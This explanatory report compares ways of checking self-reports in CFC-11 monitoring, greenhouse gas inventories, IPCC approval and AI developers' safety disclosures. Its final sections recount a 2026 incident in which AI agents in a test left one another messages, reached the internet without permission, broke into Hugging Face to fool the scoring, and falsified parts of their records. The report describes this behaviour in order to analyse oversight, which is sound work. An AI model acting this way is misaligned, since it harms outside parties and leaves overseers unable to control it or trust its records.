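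Two monitoring stations closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the search. When they recorded a burst of CFC-11, researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated that eastern China released 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and the increase as a whole accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable station nearby.

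Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had sent its own investigators. EIA's *Montreal Protocol takes steps to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports that they found companies in China's foam industry illegally making and using the gas.

The treaty's members reacted quickly. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3* (2018), they asked their scientific panel to report on the emissions, and a year later they addressed enforcement in UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*. China inspected factories, announced tougher controls and sent the members an account of its monitoring, which the secretariat circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase.

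China's inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production, far too little to account for the CFC-11 in the air. If other governments had relied on those inspections, they would have had to guess whether China had solved the problem. Atmospheric measurements showed them that emissions had dropped, even though nobody had explained exactly which factories had stopped. The measurements could not show how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because much of it is probably still inside foam and will leak out over decades.

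This kind of check lasts only as long as somebody pays for the monitoring stations. UNEP's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances* lists several decisions the members have passed on wider monitoring. But in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

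### Greenhouse gas inventories

Governments calculate most of the greenhouse gas emissions they report to the UN, using guidelines from the IPCC. For each source they multiply a measure of activity, such as the number of cows, by an emission factor, the average amount of gas per cow. The guidelines offer three methods, called tiers. Suppose a country has a million dairy cows and the default factor for its region is 50 kg of methane per cow per year. Tier 1 uses the default and gives 50,000 tonnes. Under Tier 2 the country works out its own factor from what its cows eat and how much milk they produce, which might give 60,000 tonnes. Tier 3 uses detailed models or repeated measurements.

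Tier 1 lets a country with few experts produce a usable figure, but that figure can miss changes in emissions. If farmers switched to a feed that cut methane by a fifth, a Tier 1 inventory would not show the reduction, because neither the number of cows nor the default factor would change. The guidelines therefore tell countries to use a higher tier for their largest sources where they can.

Experts from other countries review the inventories. They check whether a government has used an accepted method, left out a source or changed its figures without explanation, and they can recommend corrections. They work mainly from the government's own data, so they are more likely to find an arithmetic error than an unrecorded pipeline leak. The rules of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, require the review to be non-punitive and bar reviewers from judging whether a country's climate target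 is adequate.

Carbon dioxide from fuel is fairly easy to calculate. A tonne of a given type of coal releases nearly the same amount wherever anyone burns it, and governments already count fuel in order to tax it. Methane from oil and gas is much harder to calculate because it depends on which valves are leaking. Using satellite measurements, a team led by Lu Shen estimated in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that the world's oil and gas industry released about 30% more methane than national reports implied. In 2024, a team led by Evan Sherwin reported in *Nature* on nearly a million aerial measurements of American oil and gas sites. Emissions in the six regions covered were about three times the government's inventory estimate. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of the methane from wells.

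An average factor can easily miss a few enormous leaks, so an official who followed the guidelines honestly could have reported a figure that was far too low. A country can also report too much, against its own interest. Atmospheric measurements suggested that Britain was overstating its emissions of HFC-134a, a refrigerant, and the government lowered its figures after revising its assumptions about leaks from car air conditioners.

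Satellites and monitoring stations do not settle every disagreement about emissions. Plants and oceans absorb and release so much carbon dioxide that one country's contribution is hard to isolate in the air. For forests, national inventories and global scientific models differ by more than 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, mostly because many governments count the carbon that trees absorb naturally on managed land as removed by human activity. Better instruments cannot remove that difference, so a delegate who sees a gap between a report and an outside estimate should first ask whether both count the same emissions and removals.

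Governments and companies may not respond even to a clear signal. The UN Environment Programme alerts them when satellites spot large methane leaks. By its own count, they responded to about 1% of the alerts in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

### What makes a self-report informative

A common format helps because it requires governments to make definite claims. Chemists could use air samples to contradict the ozone reports because these gave a number close to zero, not just a statement that the country took the ozone layer seriously. In health, clearer definitions may have brought governments' scores closer to those of outsiders without any threat of punishment. But the Soviet declarations showed that a government determined to lie can still do so in a common format.

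States are more likely to make claims that others can test when there is a penalty for not reporting. Under the Montreal Protocol, failure to report is a breach, and nearly every party reports. The Biological Weapons Convention has no penalty for not reporting, and about four in ten parties had filed nothing by September 2025. A powerful state can still withhold a report if it does not fear the consequences. In 2025 the United States did not submit its annual greenhouse gas inventory by the deadline, although its officials had prepared one. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the figures through a freedom-of-information request and published them.

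The most useful check is a trace that whoever files the report cannot hide. CFC-11 was easy to detect because it spreads around the world and lasts for decades, so scientists in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan could measure it without China's permission. Governments with no atmospheric chemists could then read the result. A laboratory that secretly grows bacteria leaves no such trace unless something goes wrong, as it did in Sverdlovsk. EIA (2025) points out that even the CFC-11 case exposed weaknesses in the treaty's institutions, since the warning came from outside scientists rather than members' reports.

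An institution can require records for hazards that leave no natural trace. The laboratory in Atlanta records every movement of its smallpox stocks in an electronic system with an automatic log, and WHO's inspectors can compare the log with the freezers and the security footage. This evidence is weaker than an air sample from another country, because the laboratory owns both the log and the cameras. The comparison also could not have revealed the vials in the cardboard box, because nobody had entered them in any log that WHO would have thought to check.

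## How does the climate panel turn science into findings governments accept?

Governments without atmospheric chemists could follow the CFC-11 case because it depended on one quantity, the amount of a gas in the air. Climate change is harder to follow. A minister may want to know how much the world will warm, what that will do to harvests and how much it would cost to prevent the warming. The answers are spread across tens of thousands of studies, many of which use computer models that few governments could build or check. The IPCC's authors have to condense this research into summaries that oil exporters and low-lying island states will both accept.

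### From outline to approved summary

The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, whereas the UN's panel on AI must report every year, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Three working groups write separate reports on the physical science, the effects of climate change and mitigation (cutting emissions). Each report can run to well over a thousand pages and comes with a much shorter summary for policymakers.

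A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and what it should cover. They argue over single words even at this stage, and oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel", according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which is based partly on observing the panel's sessions from 2014 to 2022.

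Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the Bureau, a group of experts elected by the governments, selects them. For the sixth assessment, completed in 2023, it chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominees, according to Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. A government can therefore nominate a friendly scientist but cannot be sure the Bureau will choose them. About four fifths of the authors in the mitigation group worked at universities or research institutes, and another 6% came from companies, including the oil producers Saudi Aramco and Chevron.

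Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on a first draft. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who do not write the chapter but check how its authors handle the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

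Delegates then meet, usually for a week, to approve the summary line by line and by consensus. They accept the full report without negotiating its wording, and its cover has to state that they have not approved it in detail.

### A fixed vocabulary for uncertainty

IPCC authors describe uncertainty in standard terms. They judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement among the studies is low, medium or high. They combine these two judgements into a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they add a likelihood term. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

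In 2021 the panel used these terms to estimate one of the central numbers in climate science, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (high confidence). The very likely range was 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence).

A reader who has never seen a climate model can learn a lot from that finding. There may be a one-in-three chance that the warming falls outside the narrower range, and a one-in-ten chance that it falls outside the wider one. The lower limit is more certain than the upper, so the case against extreme warming is weaker than the case against very mild warming. A government that plans sea walls from the best estimate alone would miss this. Eight years of research had halved the width of the likely range, which was 1.5°C to 4.5°C in the previous assessment.

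Standard terms also let outsiders follow one claim through successive reports. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it called this "very likely". In 2013 it judged human influence "extremely likely" (at least 95%) to be the dominant cause. In 2021 it called the human contribution to warming "unequivocal". Each main statement in a summary ends with the numbers of the chapter sections that support it, so an adviser can trace it to the underlying studies.

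The authors still choose these terms by judgement, and a different team might have chosen "medium" where this one chose "high". If they judge well, no more than about one in ten "very likely" findings should turn out to be false, but nobody can yet check findings about the year 2100. Readers also misunderstand the words. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested volunteers in 24 countries, who typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. The volunteers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the text also gave the numbers.

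### The figures that governments cut in Berlin

At an approval session the authors sit on a podium and answer objections. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, the chair can send them to a "huddle" at the back of the hall. Larger disputes go to a contact group, chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The chair treats silence as agreement. If the groups fail, governments can record their disagreement or delete the passage. Governments cannot easily change a finding against the authors' will because, as De Pryck explains, that would expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

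In Berlin in April 2014, the mitigation group presented a draft summary that sorted countries into four income groups. Its diagrams indicated that much of the recent growth in emissions came from large developing economies, especially China.

The argument was mainly about how to group countries. The 1992 UN climate treaty lists the developed countries that must take the lead in cutting emissions, and neither China nor Saudi Arabia is on the list. Grouping countries by income would have put Saudi Arabia among the rich ones. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and that grouping could have become the basis for new duties.

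According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), governments cut the material from the summary because they could not agree. The Center for American Progress, which compared the approved summary with a leaked draft, noted that the full report still contained the information. Some governments objected even to that. According to Raman's *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (2014), twelve countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and the Maldives, registered reservations about the full report and its technical summary.

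The objectors had a reasonable point, because accurate graphs can draw attention to different countries. A graph of recent growth in emissions draws attention to China, while one of emissions per person, or of all emissions since 1850, draws attention to the United States and Europe. But grouping countries by income would also have helped the poorest ones. The technical summary reported that the median high-income country emitted about 13 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person in 2010, roughly nine times as much as the median low-income country. The cuts removed that comparison from the one document most ministers were likely to see.

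Authors can sometimes resist governments' changes. The philosopher John Broome, an author in the same assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from its final synthesis. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached an agreement the next day.

### Does approval commit governments or weaken the findings?

In 2009 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". On this view, a state that has accepted a sentence in front of its rivals will find it hard to dispute later. Some evidence supports this. When the International Court of Justice considered states' climate obligations in 2025, it noted that the participants, who included large oil exporters, agreed that IPCC reports are the best available science.

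But a government can approve a text and then distance itself from it. In 2018, after the panel approved the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the meeting's report saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the panel's report.

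Critics of approval worry more about what the summaries leave out. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays a journalist's account of the 2023 session, where Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the sentence did not go in. Delegates could still find the same information elsewhere in the IPCC's work, but ministers could not quote that sentence as something every government had accepted.

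*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) gives a more favourable account. The study followed one summary through every revision and found that authors made most of the changes linked to government review before the plenary opened, mainly for clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the plenary had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and nuances of expert judgement. One of the researchers, Chris Field, called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* He had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so he is not a neutral judge, but others can examine the revisions.

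Crippa and Bayer analysed 3,646 written comments that governments sent on the draft mitigation summary of 2022, before the plenary. The summary's authors took up about 31% of them and deleted text in response to 8%. Many of these changes were harmless or useful. The United States, for example, asked why solar power had only half of wind's share of electricity when the two had similar capacity. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity for the same capacity. Argentina asked them to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", but they declined at that stage.

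More worryingly, authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. Crippa and Bayer think this is because governments control research money and prestigious appointments, not because they pressure authors directly. That explanation is uncertain, since authors who worked for governments showed no such favouritism. Authors also didn't favour their own government in an experiment that randomly varied which country a comment came from. If the pattern is real, a country with few scientists on the panel has less influence over the text, even when its delegates argue well.

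Governments seem much better at removing an awkward finding than at making the summary state something false. An approved summary is therefore rather like evidence from an interested party in Milgrom's models, who may withhold facts but cannot invent them. A small country's adviser can guard against omissions by reading the technical summary, which delegates do not negotiate line by line.

### The glacier error and the review of 2010

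Parts of a report that governments do not negotiate can contain mistakes too. In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high". The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Glaciologists later calculated that the ice would have to melt about 25 times faster than in previous decades to disappear by then.

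The authors could have caught this error during review, when Japan's government asked what level of likelihood they meant. They replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but they left the date in. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by a retired geologist, Vijay Kumar Raina, who questioned the alarm over the glaciers. Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that its claim was poorly substantiated.

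Japan needed only familiarity with the IPCC's own vocabulary to ask its question, not knowledge of glaciers. The question was good indirect evaluation, but it failed because nobody made the authors answer it properly.

The IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council judged the assessment process successful overall but called for stronger review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest and clearer rules for sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also found that the 2007 assessment assigned high confidence to some statements backed by little evidence, which undermines the purpose of having standard terms for confidence.

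The IPCC made improvements as a result, according to Hicks and Ward. Governments adopted a procedure for correcting errors, and at a meeting in Kampala they revised the rules on expert review and approval sessions (IPCC 2011). These changes make a repeat of the glacier mistake less likely, but they do less to address dangers that authors leave out because they cannot agree on them.

Sea level is the best-known example. The 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but this range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the panel did not think the science could support an estimate. In 2012 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues reported that the sea had been rising by 3.2 mm a year, 60% faster than the panel's central projection. The historian Keynyn Brysse and her colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side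 of least drama", partly because their profession values restraint.

Temperature forecasts have been more accurate. A team led by Zeke Hausfather compared 17 projections from past climate models, including several that the IPCC had used, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the team allowed for differences between the expected and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate. The panel has therefore not understated everything. The risk of understatement is greatest when experts disagree about an extreme outcome, because a search for common ground will tend to leave it out. In 2021 the panel addressed this by stating that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions, and it marked the statement as low confidence.

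### Who writes the reports

For the seventh assessment, now under way, the Bureau chose 664 experts from 111 countries in August 2025. About 51% come from developing countries or countries with economies in transition (mostly former communist states), up from 44% in the sixth assessment and 37% in the fifth.

Countries differ widely within that total. According to Crippa and Bayer's figures, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India supplied 88 of the 237 authors, or 37%, in the mitigation group of the sixth assessment. India is a developing country with a large scientific establishment, and its authors may have little in common with a researcher from Chad.

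Authors can also assess only the research that exists. In 2021 the journalist Ayesha Tandon looked at the 100 most-cited climate papers of the previous five years and found that about nine in ten of their authors worked in North America, Europe or other rich regions, and fewer than one in a hundred in Africa. Her sample covers influential papers rather than everything the IPCC cites, but the panel draws on the same literature. According to the panel's own 2022 report, research on Africa received only 3.8% of global climate research funding between 1990 and 2019, and most of that money went to institutions in Europe and the United States.

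An African government may therefore find that the panel's global findings are sound but that nobody has studied the country's rivers. Adding African authors would not fill that gap until somebody pays for the measurements.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments that cannot change a finding may still be able to control when it appears. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. At the end of 2028, the parties to the Paris Agreement are due to complete a "global stocktake", a review of their collective progress that is meant to guide their next targets.

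*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes four possible timetables. Under one, governments would approve the three reports in May, July and September 2028. Another would keep the physical science report in May 2028 but move the other two to April and July 2029, after the stocktake. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted.

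Both sides say they want to include developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). India argues that a rushed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from poorer countries, who would have to review several huge drafts in quick succession. The gap in expertise is real, and even the faster timetable would deliver two of the three reports after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, though in time for the political decisions. But many of the countries with the fewest experts want the faster schedule. And Saudi Arabia and Russia, which earn much of their income from oil and gas, have an obvious reason to keep a report on mitigation away from those decisions. A government mainly worried about capacity should be willing to discuss extra staff and money for small delegations as well as a delay.

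The dispute nearly stopped the panel's work, because governments had also failed to agree on a budget for 2027. On 4 December they approved one, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* puts at $11.7 million, and postponed the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The December talks took place online. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports.

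### Agreed facts without binding limits

Over more than three decades, the IPCC has led nearly every government to accept that people are warming the planet, and to agree on roughly how fast and with what effects. Its figures have also shaped national goals. Its 2018 report found that holding warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, and many governments then adopted that date.

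Governments have accepted the panel's findings but not binding emissions limits to match. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The Paris Agreement requires each government to submit a target but lets it choose the number and sets no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2025 than in 1990.

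A lack of expertise does not appear to be the main obstacle to strict climate limits, because the best-informed governments have not been the most willing to accept them. The United States has supplied more IPCC authors than almost any other country, yet it has left the Paris Agreement twice, and in January 2026 its president ordered it to withdraw from the IPCC. Small island states with few climate scientists have campaigned for the strictest limits.

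Conflicting interests explain governments' failure to agree on emissions cuts better than doubts about the science do. Suppose there are ten identical countries. In each, a certain cut in emissions would cost $50 million and prevent $100 million of damage, spread equally over all ten. A country that acts alone pays $50 million to save itself $10 million. If all ten act, each pays $50 million and avoids $100 million of damage, so everyone gains. But any one of them would gain more by letting the other nine make the cuts. A government could therefore trust every figure in an IPCC report and still refuse to sign an agreement to cut emissions. Real countries also differ, since an oil exporter loses more from cuts than an importer does. Cheaper solar panels and batteries can do more to change this calculation than more precise science.

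Not knowing the threshold for catastrophe makes the problem worse. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared catastrophe. Most groups paid enough when they knew the exact amount needed, but groups almost always fell short when they knew only a range, because no player could be sure that a particular contribution would make the difference. Climate negotiators face the same uncertainty. The IPCC can tell them that an ice sheet becomes more likely to collapse as the world warms, but nobody can yet tell them the temperature at which it would.

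## What do governments learn from AI companies' own safety reports?

The company that builds a frontier AI model holds most of the evidence about it and largely chooses how much to publish. Some developers publish more than a hundred pages about a single model, but a ministry with good engineers could read them all and still not know which statements anyone outside the company had checked. By contrast, a delegate who doubts a sentence in an IPCC summary can trace it to published studies.

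### What companies report, and to whom

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The company chooses the format and sometimes the timing. In 2025 Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and xAI published the one for Grok 4 six weeks after release, so people were using both models before they could read about the tests.

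A safety framework is a company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models. It sets thresholds, such as a model giving a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will add if a model crosses one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed out that developers define these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or external verification. Developers can also rewrite the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

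The broadest international scheme is a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Since February 2025 it has invited AI developers to describe how they follow the Hiroshima process, a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and anyone can read and compare their answers. But the answers mostly describe procedures, and a statement such as "we assess risks before release" is very hard for an outsider to disprove.

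The European Union requires more. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and most large Western developers have signed a code of practice for complying with it, though Meta refused. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and, by the time a model goes on the European market, a report on its risks. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public sees at most a summary of the model report, and governments outside the EU have no right to the full text.

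California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also describes a duty that few other laws contain. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which may include models the public doesn't know about.

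Very few people will read these reports. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions lawmakers receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets. California will publish its own report on incidents starting in 2027. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list omits foreign governments, whose citizens use the same models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance around the world.

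China requires companies to assess the security of their public generative AI services and file the results with the internet regulator. Officials also test the services, but they look mainly for politically forbidden or otherwise illegal content.

| Report | Who receives it | Who can check it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Researchers, mostly by querying the released model | Damage to the company's reputation; possible fines in California |
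| Safety framework | The public | Readers, by comparing it with what the company later does | The same |
| Hiroshima questionnaire | The OECD, which publishes it | Nobody has the task of checking it | No penalty |
| EU model report | The AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California incident and internal-risk reports | The Office of Emergency Services | The state attorney general, through an investigation | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
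| Chinese security assessment | The internet regulator | The regulator, through its own tests | Refusal or suspension of the service |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in that much in about ten minutes, and its maximum fine in Europe would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

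California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, and a company that writes its own rule has a considerable advantage in arguing about what the rule means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

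### How complete are the reports?

Several groups have scored what companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some of the indicators and the group of companies between the two editions, so the fall may partly reflect harder indicators.

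Safety frameworks did worse. Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so even combined, the frameworks left out much of what the researchers were looking for.

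Developers publish even less about the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 widely used agents and found that the developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests. It found no information about third-party tests for 23 of the 30.

Jennifer Wang and her colleagues used public documents to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, was 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so a company that guards them very well might keep its methods secret. The researchers could not distinguish that company from a careless one, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure instead of bad practice.

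High scores are just as ambiguous, because a false statement earns the same mark as a true one, and a company that does not build the most dangerous models, such as IBM, has less to hide. Officials can use the scores mainly to decide what to ask a developer, and they would still need someone to check the answers.

### What an outside evaluator can establish

Government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", in the UN panel's words. Developers can also offer access beyond their own data, and different kinds of access let experts answer different questions.

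With queries only, an evaluator types in requests and studies the answers, much as a customer does. This can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, since one clear demonstration is enough. It is much worse at proving that a model will not do something. Suppose that an evaluator runs 1,000 independent test sessions and the model misbehaves in none of them. If the true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3%, the chance of this clean result would be

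0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the evaluator can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A company that runs a million sessions a day could still see up to 3,000 incidents daily. Models may also behave differently when they are under test, so part of the problem is a knowledge gap that developers share.

Internal records include transcripts of a model's behavior in training and use, unpublished test results, and staff messages. An evaluator can use them to check whether a system card presents every test the company ran or only those with the best results, and when the company first noticed a problem. The records reveal little about situations that have not yet arisen. The company may also choose which records to hand over, so the evaluator needs a way to tell whether the selection is fair.

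An evaluator with the weights can run the model for as long as necessary without the company watching, remove its safeguards, retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear, and examine its internal activity. Stephen Casper and his colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because they rarely show why a model behaves as it does. But an evaluator could not learn from the weights whether managers had ignored a warning. Each extra copy of the weights could also be stolen, though the evaluator could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises.

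A government needs at least good query access to a model, and preferably the weights, to find out whether the model could help a terrorist. To find out whether a company handled an accident responsibly, it needs records. The events of July 2026 mostly raised the second question.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a hacking test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had asked them to solve practice tasks, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Readers can work out most of what each party knew from a technical report OpenAI later published.

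| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that it did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed a breakdown of an internal system | Responders, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not see why the messages mattered |
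| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not noticed the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, though not whose agents had done it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the connection | OpenAI and then Hugging Face |
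| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | Everyone |

If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked anyone, an honest official at the company would probably have said no. A heavier penalty for lying would not have changed that answer, just as it would not have revealed the forgotten smallpox vials. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, but OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, 55 days later. It acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A regulator that had received those signals in June might also have missed their meaning, but it could have asked why the test was still running.

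The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The platform had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The attack had left evidence on computers that OpenAI did not control, much as CFC-11 had drifted to monitoring stations that China did not control. When agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure later in July, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

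A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reported. California's law did not require a report to the state, because it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

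Even American officials had to press for details. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July OpenAI was promising a technical report but had given no date for it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly seeking answers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that California went further and issued a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. Most foreign governments would find it far harder to make a San Francisco company hand over documents.

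### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI also invited outsiders to its offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, for a total of six days. On 26 August, METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which any government can read. The UN's scientific panel has since issued a brief on the incident.

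METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also corrected OpenAI's first account, which suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. This matters for preventing a repeat, because securing the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

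The investigators had extensive access to records but none to the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and said its own researchers could not use either. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the limits of that sample in a draft, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether each sender appeared in the transcripts. It estimated that the agents in its collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An official with no training in AI could understand this check and ask for it in other cases.

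In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that this model made mistakes and said it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. METR had little choice in the time available, but a government would be right to treat the finer details with caution.

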